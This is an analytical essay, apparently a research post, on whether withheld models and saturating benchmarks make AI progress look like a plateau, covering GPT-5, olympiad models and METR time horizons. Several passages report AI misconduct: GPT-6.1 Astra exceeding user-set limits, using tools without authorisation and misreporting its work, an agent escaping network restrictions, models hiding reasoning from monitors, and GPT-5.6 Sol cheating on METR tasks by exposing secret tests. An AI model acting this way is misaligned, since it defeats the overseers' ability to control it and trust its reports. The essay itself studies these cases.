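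Neither reason implies a plateau, but the safeguards do leave a lasting shortfall in particular fields. When a request to Fable 5 triggers a filter for cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic's early data showed at least 95% of sessions running entirely on Fable 5, so most users would rarely notice. But anyone testing Fable 5 on hacking tasks would partly be measuring Opus 4.8, and could find little progress in the field where progress had worried Anthropic most.

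### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had dropped the plan. People had expected a major improvement, above all in handling tasks without human help, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

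Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is done. It was also worse at staying within the limits that users set. It carried on without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting back to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

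OpenAI is unlikely to have called GPT-6.1 Astra too dangerous to hide a disappointing model, because what it admitted was more damaging than a small gain in test scores. It said the model had deceived testers, in a month when it was already answering for agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Outsiders know that Astra improved on its predecessor but can't say by how much, because OpenAI gave no set of scores like the one Anthropic published for Mythos Preview. The gain in overall ability may have been a few points at most, since only weeks separated the two models.

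Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent inside its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. If training for persistence also produces overreach, a model can become better at finishing tasks but less useful to the people who set them. Progress in models that a company is willing to sell could then slow while raw ability keeps rising. The slowdown would be real for customers, but it would falsely suggest that the most capable internal models had plateaued.

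Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior. If that succeeds, much of the unreleased improvement should reach the public in a later release. The company had also paused some training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions. Any gap in releases that followed would therefore reflect both a delayed release and a partial pause in development.

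### The mathematics model

Outsiders sometimes see the work of a model that has not been released. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", that many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The model was still unreleased on 24 November, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

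Computer-checked proofs are good evidence of ability, and in one respect better than a company's benchmark scores, because anyone can rerun the check. But they don't show when OpenAI finished training the model, how many attempts failed, or how well it does outside mathematics. The same information was missing for OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model. An observer can conclude that the internal frontier in mathematics was ahead of the public one in autumn 2026, but can't measure the lead in months or ECI points.

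### Would each reason make the lag grow?

Since only a growing lag flattens the public trend, the motives for holding models back matter less than whether they get stronger with time. Cost does not necessarily do so. Suppose a new model costs k times what customers will pay to run, and running costs fall fourfold a year, the pace that Amodei guessed at for efficiency in general. The company then has to wait

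12 × log₄(k) months

before it can sell the model. A model that is twice too expensive waits six months and one that is four times too expensive waits a year. If each generation starts out equally overpriced, every wait is equally long and the slope doesn't change. The lag grows only if new models outrun their customers' budgets by more each time. A company can also skip the wait by training a smaller model on the large one's output, as SemiAnalysis believes Anthropic did, and the public then gets most of the gain at once.

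Rivals can use the same technique, usually called distillation, to train their own models on a released model's answers. Patel and colleagues consider this a main reason why many open-source and Chinese developers caught up with GPT-4 so quickly. None of the companies in the table gave it as the reason for withholding a model, but Fable 5 has filters that block prompts Anthropic identifies as attempts to extract its abilities for rival systems. Such filters let a company sell its best model and protect it, as long as they work. If they fail, the motive to withhold strengthens as the leader's advantage grows, and the lag could grow too.

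Safety is the reason most likely to lengthen the lag. Misuse by customers delayed Mythos Preview, and Anthropic needed about two months after the announcement to build filters it trusted. It can reuse much of that work for the next model. Misconduct by the model itself, which stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, may be harder to fix. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills about models that learn to cheat for rewards and to hide their reasoning from the people who monitor it. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest models, but others think the problem can be solved. If methods for controlling models improve more slowly than the models themselves, each generation will be held back longer than the last, and some will never be released. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements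 could slow its releases.

Security measures mainly aim to stop thieves from copying a model's trained parameters, and selling access over the internet doesn't hand those over. A company worried about theft has to act before the model exists, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining for a recent model. That kind of delay doesn't lengthen the time between training and release.

Commercial considerations, such as a planned share offering, can lead a company to release a model early or hold it for a better week. The Decoder expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to time their strongest models to suit their planned offerings, and Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it had filed confidentially to go public. Delays of this kind last weeks or months, and there is no reason for them to accumulate.

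A company may also gain more from using a model internally than from selling it, as Stix and colleagues argued. If that were common, the lag before release would grow as models became better at research. The evidence so far is one contested case, 3.5 Opus, and some guesswork. The Algorithmic Bridge argued in January 2025 that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use, though its author called the idea pure speculation. Mythos Preview is a reason for caution. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one, and attributed the model's unusually large gains to causes other than AI doing the research. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

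Companies could partly release their best models by offering them only through products for business, science and mathematics, according to Business Today's account of Mills's reporting. The public wouldn't have access to the models' full abilities. Outsiders would see the results of the most advanced internal models but couldn't test the models themselves, as is already the case with OpenAI's mathematical results.

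### What known cases leave out

The table includes only held-back models that became publicly known. Anthropic had promised 3.5 Opus on its website, and Mythos Preview leaked because someone there left a default setting unchanged. OpenAI had scheduled a launch for GPT-6.1 Astra, and it wanted credit for its mathematics. These cases prove that companies hold strong models back, but we can't use them to estimate what share of models goes unreleased or how long a typical one is held back.

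The withheld models that outsiders know about are unlikely to be a random sample. Companies have reason to publicise an unreleased model that solves famous problems, but very little reason to publicise a large training run that came out badly. Amodei mentions in passing that companies sometimes train larger models that aren't ready, or that need more than one try. Several such failures in a row would be the most direct evidence of a real plateau, but outsiders are least likely to hear about them. A list of known withheld models therefore makes false plateau signals look more common, relative to real slowdowns, than they are.

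Even the known cases are easy to overlook. In 2022 Anthropic initially kept the first version of Claude from the public entirely, but the commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos Preview the first model a company had withheld this way since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

The withheld models in the table all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may also hold models back. Google and Meta both showed internal models to METR's evaluators in the spring of 2026, and Bloomberg's 2024 account of a disappointing Gemini came from unnamed people, not a Google announcement. A company that trails the leaders has less to gain by waiting. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Meta released Muse Spark, its first frontier model under a new head of AI. Muse Spark ranked only fourth on a widely used index of public models, so unless Meta had something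 better in reserve, it gave up no lead by releasing it.

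## GPT-5 in August 2025: a release that was read as a plateau

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a strong new model that it did not plan to release for months. Less than three weeks later it released a different model, GPT-5, and many commentators and at least one White House adviser took GPT-5 as evidence that rapid progress towards human-level AI had been an illusion. Their error may have come partly from what OpenAI had not released and partly from misreading models that were already public.

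### From the olympiad to the backlash

On 19 July Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. The model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, a standard that only 67 of the 630 human contestants reached, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. It wrote full proofs in ordinary language under the contest's time limits. OpenAI had not entered the contest, so three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind did enter. Its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, also earned 35 points, and Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified the result.

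In a thread that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Wei added that GPT-5 was coming soon but that OpenAI would release nothing with this level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would be "many months" (The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon*). Before GPT-5 came out, one commenter on Redwood Research's blog wrote that it might be significantly behind what OpenAI had internally.

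OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and the launch went badly. The router, which decides whether a quick model or a slower reasoning model answers a question, malfunctioned. Users also ran into tight usage limits and disliked the model's colder manner, and OpenAI soon brought back the older GPT-4o. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

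According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, the general story by the following week was that GPT-5 was underwhelming and AI was fast approaching its limits. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". In the *New York Times*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, wrote that "GPT-5 shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations.

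### What White House advisers said

The best-known official statement came from David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, who wrote on X on 9 August that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He was referring to the predictions of people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarized his message as saying that the fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched.

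Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the full text, in which Sacks was more careful than its reputation suggests. He praised strong improvements in quality and price, warned that the situation could change, and did not name GPT-5 or claim that progress had stopped. He argued that if AI were about to improve itself rapidly, one company's model would leave the rest behind, but the leading companies' models scored about the same and kept overtaking one another.

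The unreleased models' results are consistent with his view on that point, since OpenAI and Google had both earned 35 points in the same month. But his inference from public releases is weaker than he made it sound. If a company kept a self-improving model internal, as Stix and colleagues expect, the products on sale would keep overtaking one another.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further. In the weeks after the launch he wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match human experts in most mental work) had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He said he would write about it separately, and readers took GPT-5 to be his evidence. Of the official statements, this is the clearest case of drawing a conclusion about AI in general from one release. The release did support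 him if "imminent" meant within six months, because outsiders could learn something from it about what OpenAI was ready to sell. But if he meant within several years, one product from one company could prove very little, especially when that company had just announced something stronger.

The same idea seems to have spread informally. Dave Kasten, whom acquaintances in Washington consult about AI policy, said that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". This is a single anecdote, and Kasten disagreed that GPT-5 was a failure.

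### What the public numbers showed

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 was a modest improvement on its predecessors and close to the existing trend. It scores 150.0, against 148.0 for o3-pro, which OpenAI had released in June. That gain of 2.0 points is close to the 2.5 expected over two months at the usual rate of 15 points a year. The gain since o1, which scored 142.7 in December 2024, is 7.3 points in under eight months, or about 11 a year. That is somewhat below the usual rate, but each score is uncertain by several points, so the shortfall is hard to distinguish from noise.

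In August 2025 nobody could look up those values, because Epoch AI later used GPT-5 to fix the scale. METR's time horizons were available, however. METR first estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours, and Transformer pointed out within days that this fitted the existing exponential trend. In its revised table of January 2026, METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and o3 at 121. OpenAI had released o3 only 113 days before GPT-5, so the horizon was doubling about every four and a half months. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, GPT-5 would have reached about 175 minutes.

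The name GPT-5 raised expectations that these numbers could not meet. People expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released only one notable model, GPT-3.5, between those two. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o3-pro. GPT-5 scores almost 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and the models available to customers by June had already gained about 22 of those points. Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided much of the confusion by calling o3 GPT-5.

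OpenAI could also have built a larger model than GPT-5. Altman said the company was short of chips and had chosen to make a model that was cheap to run, although it could have trained another giant model that many people would have wanted to use.

### How far ahead the olympiad models were

Outsiders have never been able to test OpenAI's olympiad model, but Google published scores for its own. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced a set of olympiad-level tests and reported scores for both public models and Google's gold-medal model. The short-answer test has 400 problems. The proof test has 30 easier problems and 30 harder ones, and human experts graded every proof from 0 to 7.

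| Model | Who could use it in August 2025 | Short answers | Easier proofs | Harder proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | General public | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | General public | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Subscribers paying $250 a month | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think, gold-medal version | Google and a small group of academics | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

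On the harder proofs GPT-5 earned one point fewer than o3 out of 210, so someone who judged OpenAI's progress by this test alone would have seen none. Google's unreleased model scored more than three times as high. Its lead was much smaller on short answers, which suggests the gap was widest in long, rigorous arguments. The comparison also favours Google somewhat, because its researchers used these tests while developing the gold-medal model.

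Outsiders could reach some of this hidden ability by using more computation. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had three public models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each draft a proof, improve it, check it for errors and correct it, over and over. The pipeline accepted a proof only after it had passed five checks in a row. With each of the three models, it solved five of the six IMO problems. In a separate evaluation without the pipeline, GPT-5 earned only 38.1% of the points, even though it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each problem.

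Luong and colleagues also ran the pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their harder proofs. It raised the score from 17.6% to 24.8%, which closes about a seventh of the gap to the gold-medal model. On the problems that medallists had written specially for the test, the gain was less than two percentage points. More computation helped outsiders a great deal on one contest but only a little on this broader set, so most of Google's lead on those problems must have come from something other than giving a public model more time to think.

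### When paying users caught up

Google released a variant of its gold-medal model almost at once, making Gemini 2.5 Deep Think available on 1 August to subscribers of its most expensive plan. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* explains that the gold-medal model takes hours on complex problems, while the released variant is faster but reaches only bronze level on the 2025 IMO by internal evaluations. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, describes the public version as a helpful research assistant with limited creativity.

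On 4 December Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to the same subscribers and said that it built on the gold-medal variants (Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). 9to5Google (2026) reported that an upgrade on 12 February 2026 came with an explicit claim of gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. The gap between announcing this ability and selling it lasted from four and a half months to just under seven, depending on which release first matched the original. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a collection of published results, lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 76.7% on the harder proofs, above the gold-medal model's 65.7%, but does not specify which version was tested.

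The date is less clear for OpenAI. Wizwand lists GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version of GPT-5, at 28.6% on the harder proofs and GPT-5.2 Thinking, a later model, at 35.7%. It has no score for the stronger GPT-5.2 Pro. In January 2026, six months after the olympiad announcement, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had appeared to be open, and other software translated the proofs into a form that a computer could check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) plays down the achievement, since one problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, and others were minor and could be solved with known methods. OpenAI's customers had a strong mathematical model by then, but it is unknown whether it matched the one from July. In the meantime, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek had promised that a "much better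 version" of the olympiad model would come out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

### If every model had been public

If OpenAI had released its olympiad model alongside GPT-5, and if that model had been as far ahead in everything as Google's was in mathematics (a generous assumption), its lead would have been four and a half to seven months. At 15 points a year, that is roughly 6 to 9 points on Epoch AI's index. The August release would then have scored about 8 to 11 points above o3-pro instead of 2, and it would have been hard to argue that progress had hit a wall.

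The true figure was probably much lower. OpenAI described the olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoning model, and Transformer reports that an OpenAI system also scored well enough for gold at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Both contests set hard, self-contained problems with clear standards of success, so they are poor evidence of ability in writing, office work or long software projects.

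Most users would have been just as disappointed. The olympiad model would not have fixed the router, raised the usage limits or restored GPT-4o's personality, and a model that needs hours for a hard question is little use in ordinary conversation. The press would still have judged GPT-5 against the leap to GPT-4. The people most likely to have reacted differently were those asking Krishnan's question, how near human-level AI was, because the ability of the best model matters more to them than how pleasant the cheap one is. They already had the headline result in July, but they lacked the ordinary benchmark scores that would have let them place the model on the same chart as GPT-5. On this evidence, misreading of public information caused more of the error than secrecy did.

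### The case that GPT-5 did show a slowdown

The critics had real evidence. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the *Financial Times* that people had expected to discover something totally new and had not. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, and his colleagues found that GPT-5 was consistently mid-tier across tasks, though cheap and quick. On hard proofs, it was no better than o3. METR had also just reported that AI agents often wrote code that passed automatic tests but needed more work before anyone could use it, so rising test scores may have overstated practical gains.

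Marcus's claim about scaling is harder to judge, because GPT-5 was a poor test of it. Transformer argued that GPT-5 was not significantly bigger than its predecessors and that nobody should have expected a large jump from it. Marcus could fairly reply that a company confident in the value of a bigger model would have obtained the chips to build and sell one. Altman's chip shortage and Marcus's diminishing returns could each explain why OpenAI didn't, so that decision alone doesn't establish which of them was right.

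The broader claim that AI as a whole was levelling off did turn out to be wrong. By 23 April 2026 the best public score on Epoch AI's index had reached 161.7, up 11.7 points in eight and a half months. That rate, more than 16 points a year, was faster than in the months leading up to GPT-5. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved 31% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems, up from a previous best of 19% (The Decoder).

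Other sceptical conclusions held up. Marginal Revolution's post praised GPT-5 but still argued that it counted against the more extreme scenarios, a conclusion consistent with steady progress. Marcus himself put AGI roughly 8 to 15 years away, which would leave governments with a great deal to prepare for.

### Effects on policy

No known policy decision can be traced to GPT-5's reception. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said that Washington had stopped treating AGI as a risk and had turned to spreading American chips and models worldwide, but the White House's AI Action Plan already promoted exports of American AI when it was published on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5 came out. Krishnan restated that aim in September when he described the race with China as a contest to get most of the world using American technology (Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*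 (2025)).

Of the policy decisions that the reaction to GPT-5 might have influenced, the closest in date is President Trump's agreement in August to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Transformer covered it in the same issue as the GPT-5 backlash but did not say that one caused the other. It also noted reports that White House technology policy staff had not vetted the proposal. If those reports were right, the staff's opinion of GPT-5 can't have had much influence on the agreement.

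GPT-5 may also have led officials to put off decisions, which is harder to detect. Someone who shelved a testing requirement because AI seemed to be slowing might never have written the reason down. Any such effect on Krishnan did not last. Before he left the White House at the end of June 2026, he helped broker deals for early access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

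## How public benchmarks lag behind the models

In August 2025, METR's time horizons gave a steadier picture of GPT-5 than newspapers did, partly because METR still had plenty of tasks that the model failed. Within months, it was running short of such tasks. Public benchmarks can lag behind models in two ways, both of which add to the release lag. A new model doesn't appear on a chart until somebody has run enough tests, and a test that models have nearly mastered can't measure further gains. Either problem could make progress look flat to outsiders, even if a company released its best model the day it was finished.

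### Waiting for a score

Most outside testers can start only when a company puts a model on sale, though there are exceptions. METR (2026), for example, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, before the model's general release in July. But METR can't keep up with every launch. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as a 30-person nonprofit, and METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure a model only some time after release, or not at all. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but didn't add the result to its chart until 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the model.

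Changes in method also reduce the number of models a benchmark covers. When METR (2026) moved its chart to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models measured on the old set. Companies had withdrawn some of the rest, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

An index takes longer to cover a new model than a single test does, because it needs several scores per model. In the table behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, an unreleased system, has a row but no ECI value. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, has no value either, so a value can be missing because of too little testing as well as secrecy. Published values also change. The same edition put GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, and a later one put it at 161.7, though the model itself had not changed. At 15 points a year, that difference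 equals nearly two months of progress.

As with the release lag, a steady wait for scores only shifts the public trend line later, while a growing wait flattens it. The wait may grow, because stronger models leave the ECI with fewer of the mid-range scores it requires. Harder tests would fix that, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks* points out that each generation of them costs more to build. GPQA's price of about $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024.

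### How a time horizon runs out of room

The ECI's formula shows how gains in a benchmark score shrink near its ceiling. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, a model that improves from 143 to 148 points on the index should go from about 38% to about 63%, while one that improves from 160 to 165 should go from about 96% to about 98%. Both five-point gains represent four months of progress, but the second is hard to see on a chart of ARC-AGI scores.

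METR's time horizon was meant to escape this by measuring tasks in hours and not in percentages. METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to the model's success rates and find where it crosses 50%. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

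p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

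The fit was weak for Claude Opus 4.6 near the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the model's horizons as 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.5. The longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, according to Todd, and the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed at a task of that length 40% of the time. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same β would succeed 54% of the time. If METR had five tasks of that length, it would have to tell the two models apart by expected totals of 2 and 2.7 successes.

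METR later estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task suite has few very long tasks and that METR guessed more often than it measured how long people would need for them. These weaknesses can produce a false jump on a chart shortly before a false plateau.

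A benchmark can show a false plateau when models exceed the range it measures reliably. METR lists the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that task suite. Suppose the best model's horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every four months. It would pass 16 hours by the end of March and reach 96 hours a year after the start. A chart that plotted every later model at 16 hours would show growth of a third over that year, when the true growth was eightfold. METR guards against this by labelling the figure as a lower bound, but screenshots of the chart don't always keep the label. According to The Indian Express, researchers and investors study the chart for signs that the boom is tapering off.

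A benchmark can measure progress for longer if it requires a higher success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the claim that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph, because the tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% success and more at 95%. He is right about the headroom. If a model's time horizon at 80% success starts at one hour, it needs four doublings to reach 16 hours, which would take 16 months at the recent pace. The graph should therefore still measure progress at 80% for over a year after it stops doing so at 50%.

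The same problem affects other measures. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scores at least 98% on ten of the study's benchmarks. The estimate is 7.2 hours, with an interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit. Adding hypothetical benchmarks that Astra hasn't mastered lowers the middle estimate, in some versions to as little as 25 minutes.

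The trend in METR's chart is more reliable than the individual points. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long each task takes a human, including tasks that no human finished. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which can't be tested without more of METR's data.

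### One model, three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol raised another problem, cheating, which longer tasks won't solve. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the problem. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how those attempts are treated.

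| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

On the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol falls slightly below Opus 4.6, a model five months older, and an observer could take that for a stall. If the cheating counts as success, the same data look like explosive progress. None of the methods shows how often the model would have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts comes closest in intent, but it removes data from several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

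METR called none of the three a robust measurement. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. That is reasonable for a safety decision, but it does little to show whether progress has departed from the trend, because the judgment partly relies on that trend.

### METR's update of November 2026

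On 20 November METR published new results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. With these additions, some abilities were still improving exponentially. So, at least for these abilities, the old chart flattened because of the limits of the original tasks.

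Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, the critic of GPT-5 quoted earlier, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results didn't surprise him.

Those results show a weakness, but they can't yet show a trend, because a score of zero hides small gains just as a perfect score does. The next generation of models may come closer to designing useful tests and still score zero. Experts also need time to judge the designs, so such results will probably arrive slowly.

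Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they write in the second half of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks let benchmarks measure more capable models, but they don't remove the delay from the months a model spends inside a company before release.

### Two scales for Mythos Preview

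On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend. The implied acceleration depends on where the new trend begins. If it begins with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's pace nearly doubles, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it begins with Opus 4.6, the pace more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4, but that last figure comes from a single step between two models.

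Epoch AI had not yet scored Mythos Preview on its public index, so the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's numbers to that scale and got about 161. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the frontier would reach 160 eight months later, so Mythos Preview looked nearly on trend. Marcus cited this as a reason for calm.

A commenter under Todd's essay pointed out, though, that Naam's figure uses Anthropic's own data, converted to another scale so that readers could compare Claude with models from OpenAI and Google. The figure is therefore not independent evidence about the model, but the comparison explains much of the disagreement. Anthropic's line includes only Claude models, which had been trailing their rivals. On Epoch AI's table, Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, against 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in the same week. Mythos Preview's 161 is 5.7 points above Opus 4.6 but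 only 3.3 above GPT-5.4 Pro, the best rival on sale when Anthropic announced Mythos, so part of the jump was Anthropic catching up.

Other explanations could account for some of the rest. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and long-task tests, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's index. If so, both indexes may be accurate for what they measure. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its internal tests, though outsiders can't check this without access to the tests. This could happen even without training on the questions, because a company that picks among versions of a model by their scores on certain tests will gradually favour versions that suit those tests.

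The link between the two scales also rests on little data. Few Claude models have a value on both, and Naam had to extrapolate beyond the best of them to place Mythos Preview. Todd adds that Anthropic's numbers are too high because it set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, the later and stronger one. The error would have this effect if GPT-5 stays fixed at 150, because the 20 points between the two models then cover a smaller real difference, which inflates every score above GPT-5. This exaggerates the gains in points but not the acceleration, since it stretches the old and new trends equally.

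The index that suggested a steadier pace had less independent evidence behind it than it seemed to, and the index that suggested a sharp acceleration reflected one company's catch-up as well as its progress. Todd thought the most likely reasons for the jump were a fluke or an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Later data made a fluke less likely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate from the AECI, which includes models still unreleased in October, was 1.9 times the earlier pace.

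OpenAI also keeps its own version of the index, where the difference is much smaller. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts OpenAI's figure at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 and Epoch AI's at 14 since late 2024. Because the periods differ, even this small gap may not be due to differences between the tests.

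### Public questions and private ones

Some benchmarks publish their questions and others keep them private. A comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, suggests that this choice matters a great deal. For each benchmark, the comparison sets score thresholds, usually every 5%, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

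By the spring of 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Both gaps had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

The most likely reason is that some developers of open models let published questions get into their training data, or train towards the tests. Their models then score higher on public benchmarks than their general ability warrants, so the gap to the leading models looks smaller than it is. Someone who judged the field by public tests might wrongly conclude that the leaders had stopped pulling away.

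Several things could instead make the private gap look too large. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve them badly. Some of the private tests also aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath questions, and companies' models have been given ARC-AGI puzzles during testing. Both problems would favour closed models. The comparison also depended on judgements about which data points to accept. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of these, though people reviewed its decisions. The two sets of tests show the same shape over time, which gives more confidence in the trend than in the exact sizes of the gaps.

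This result doesn't apply directly to withheld models. A company's released and unreleased models are presumably trained on similar data, so leaked questions would raise the scores of both. But a low ceiling would narrow the gap between their scores on any test, public or private.

### When tests make progress look too fast

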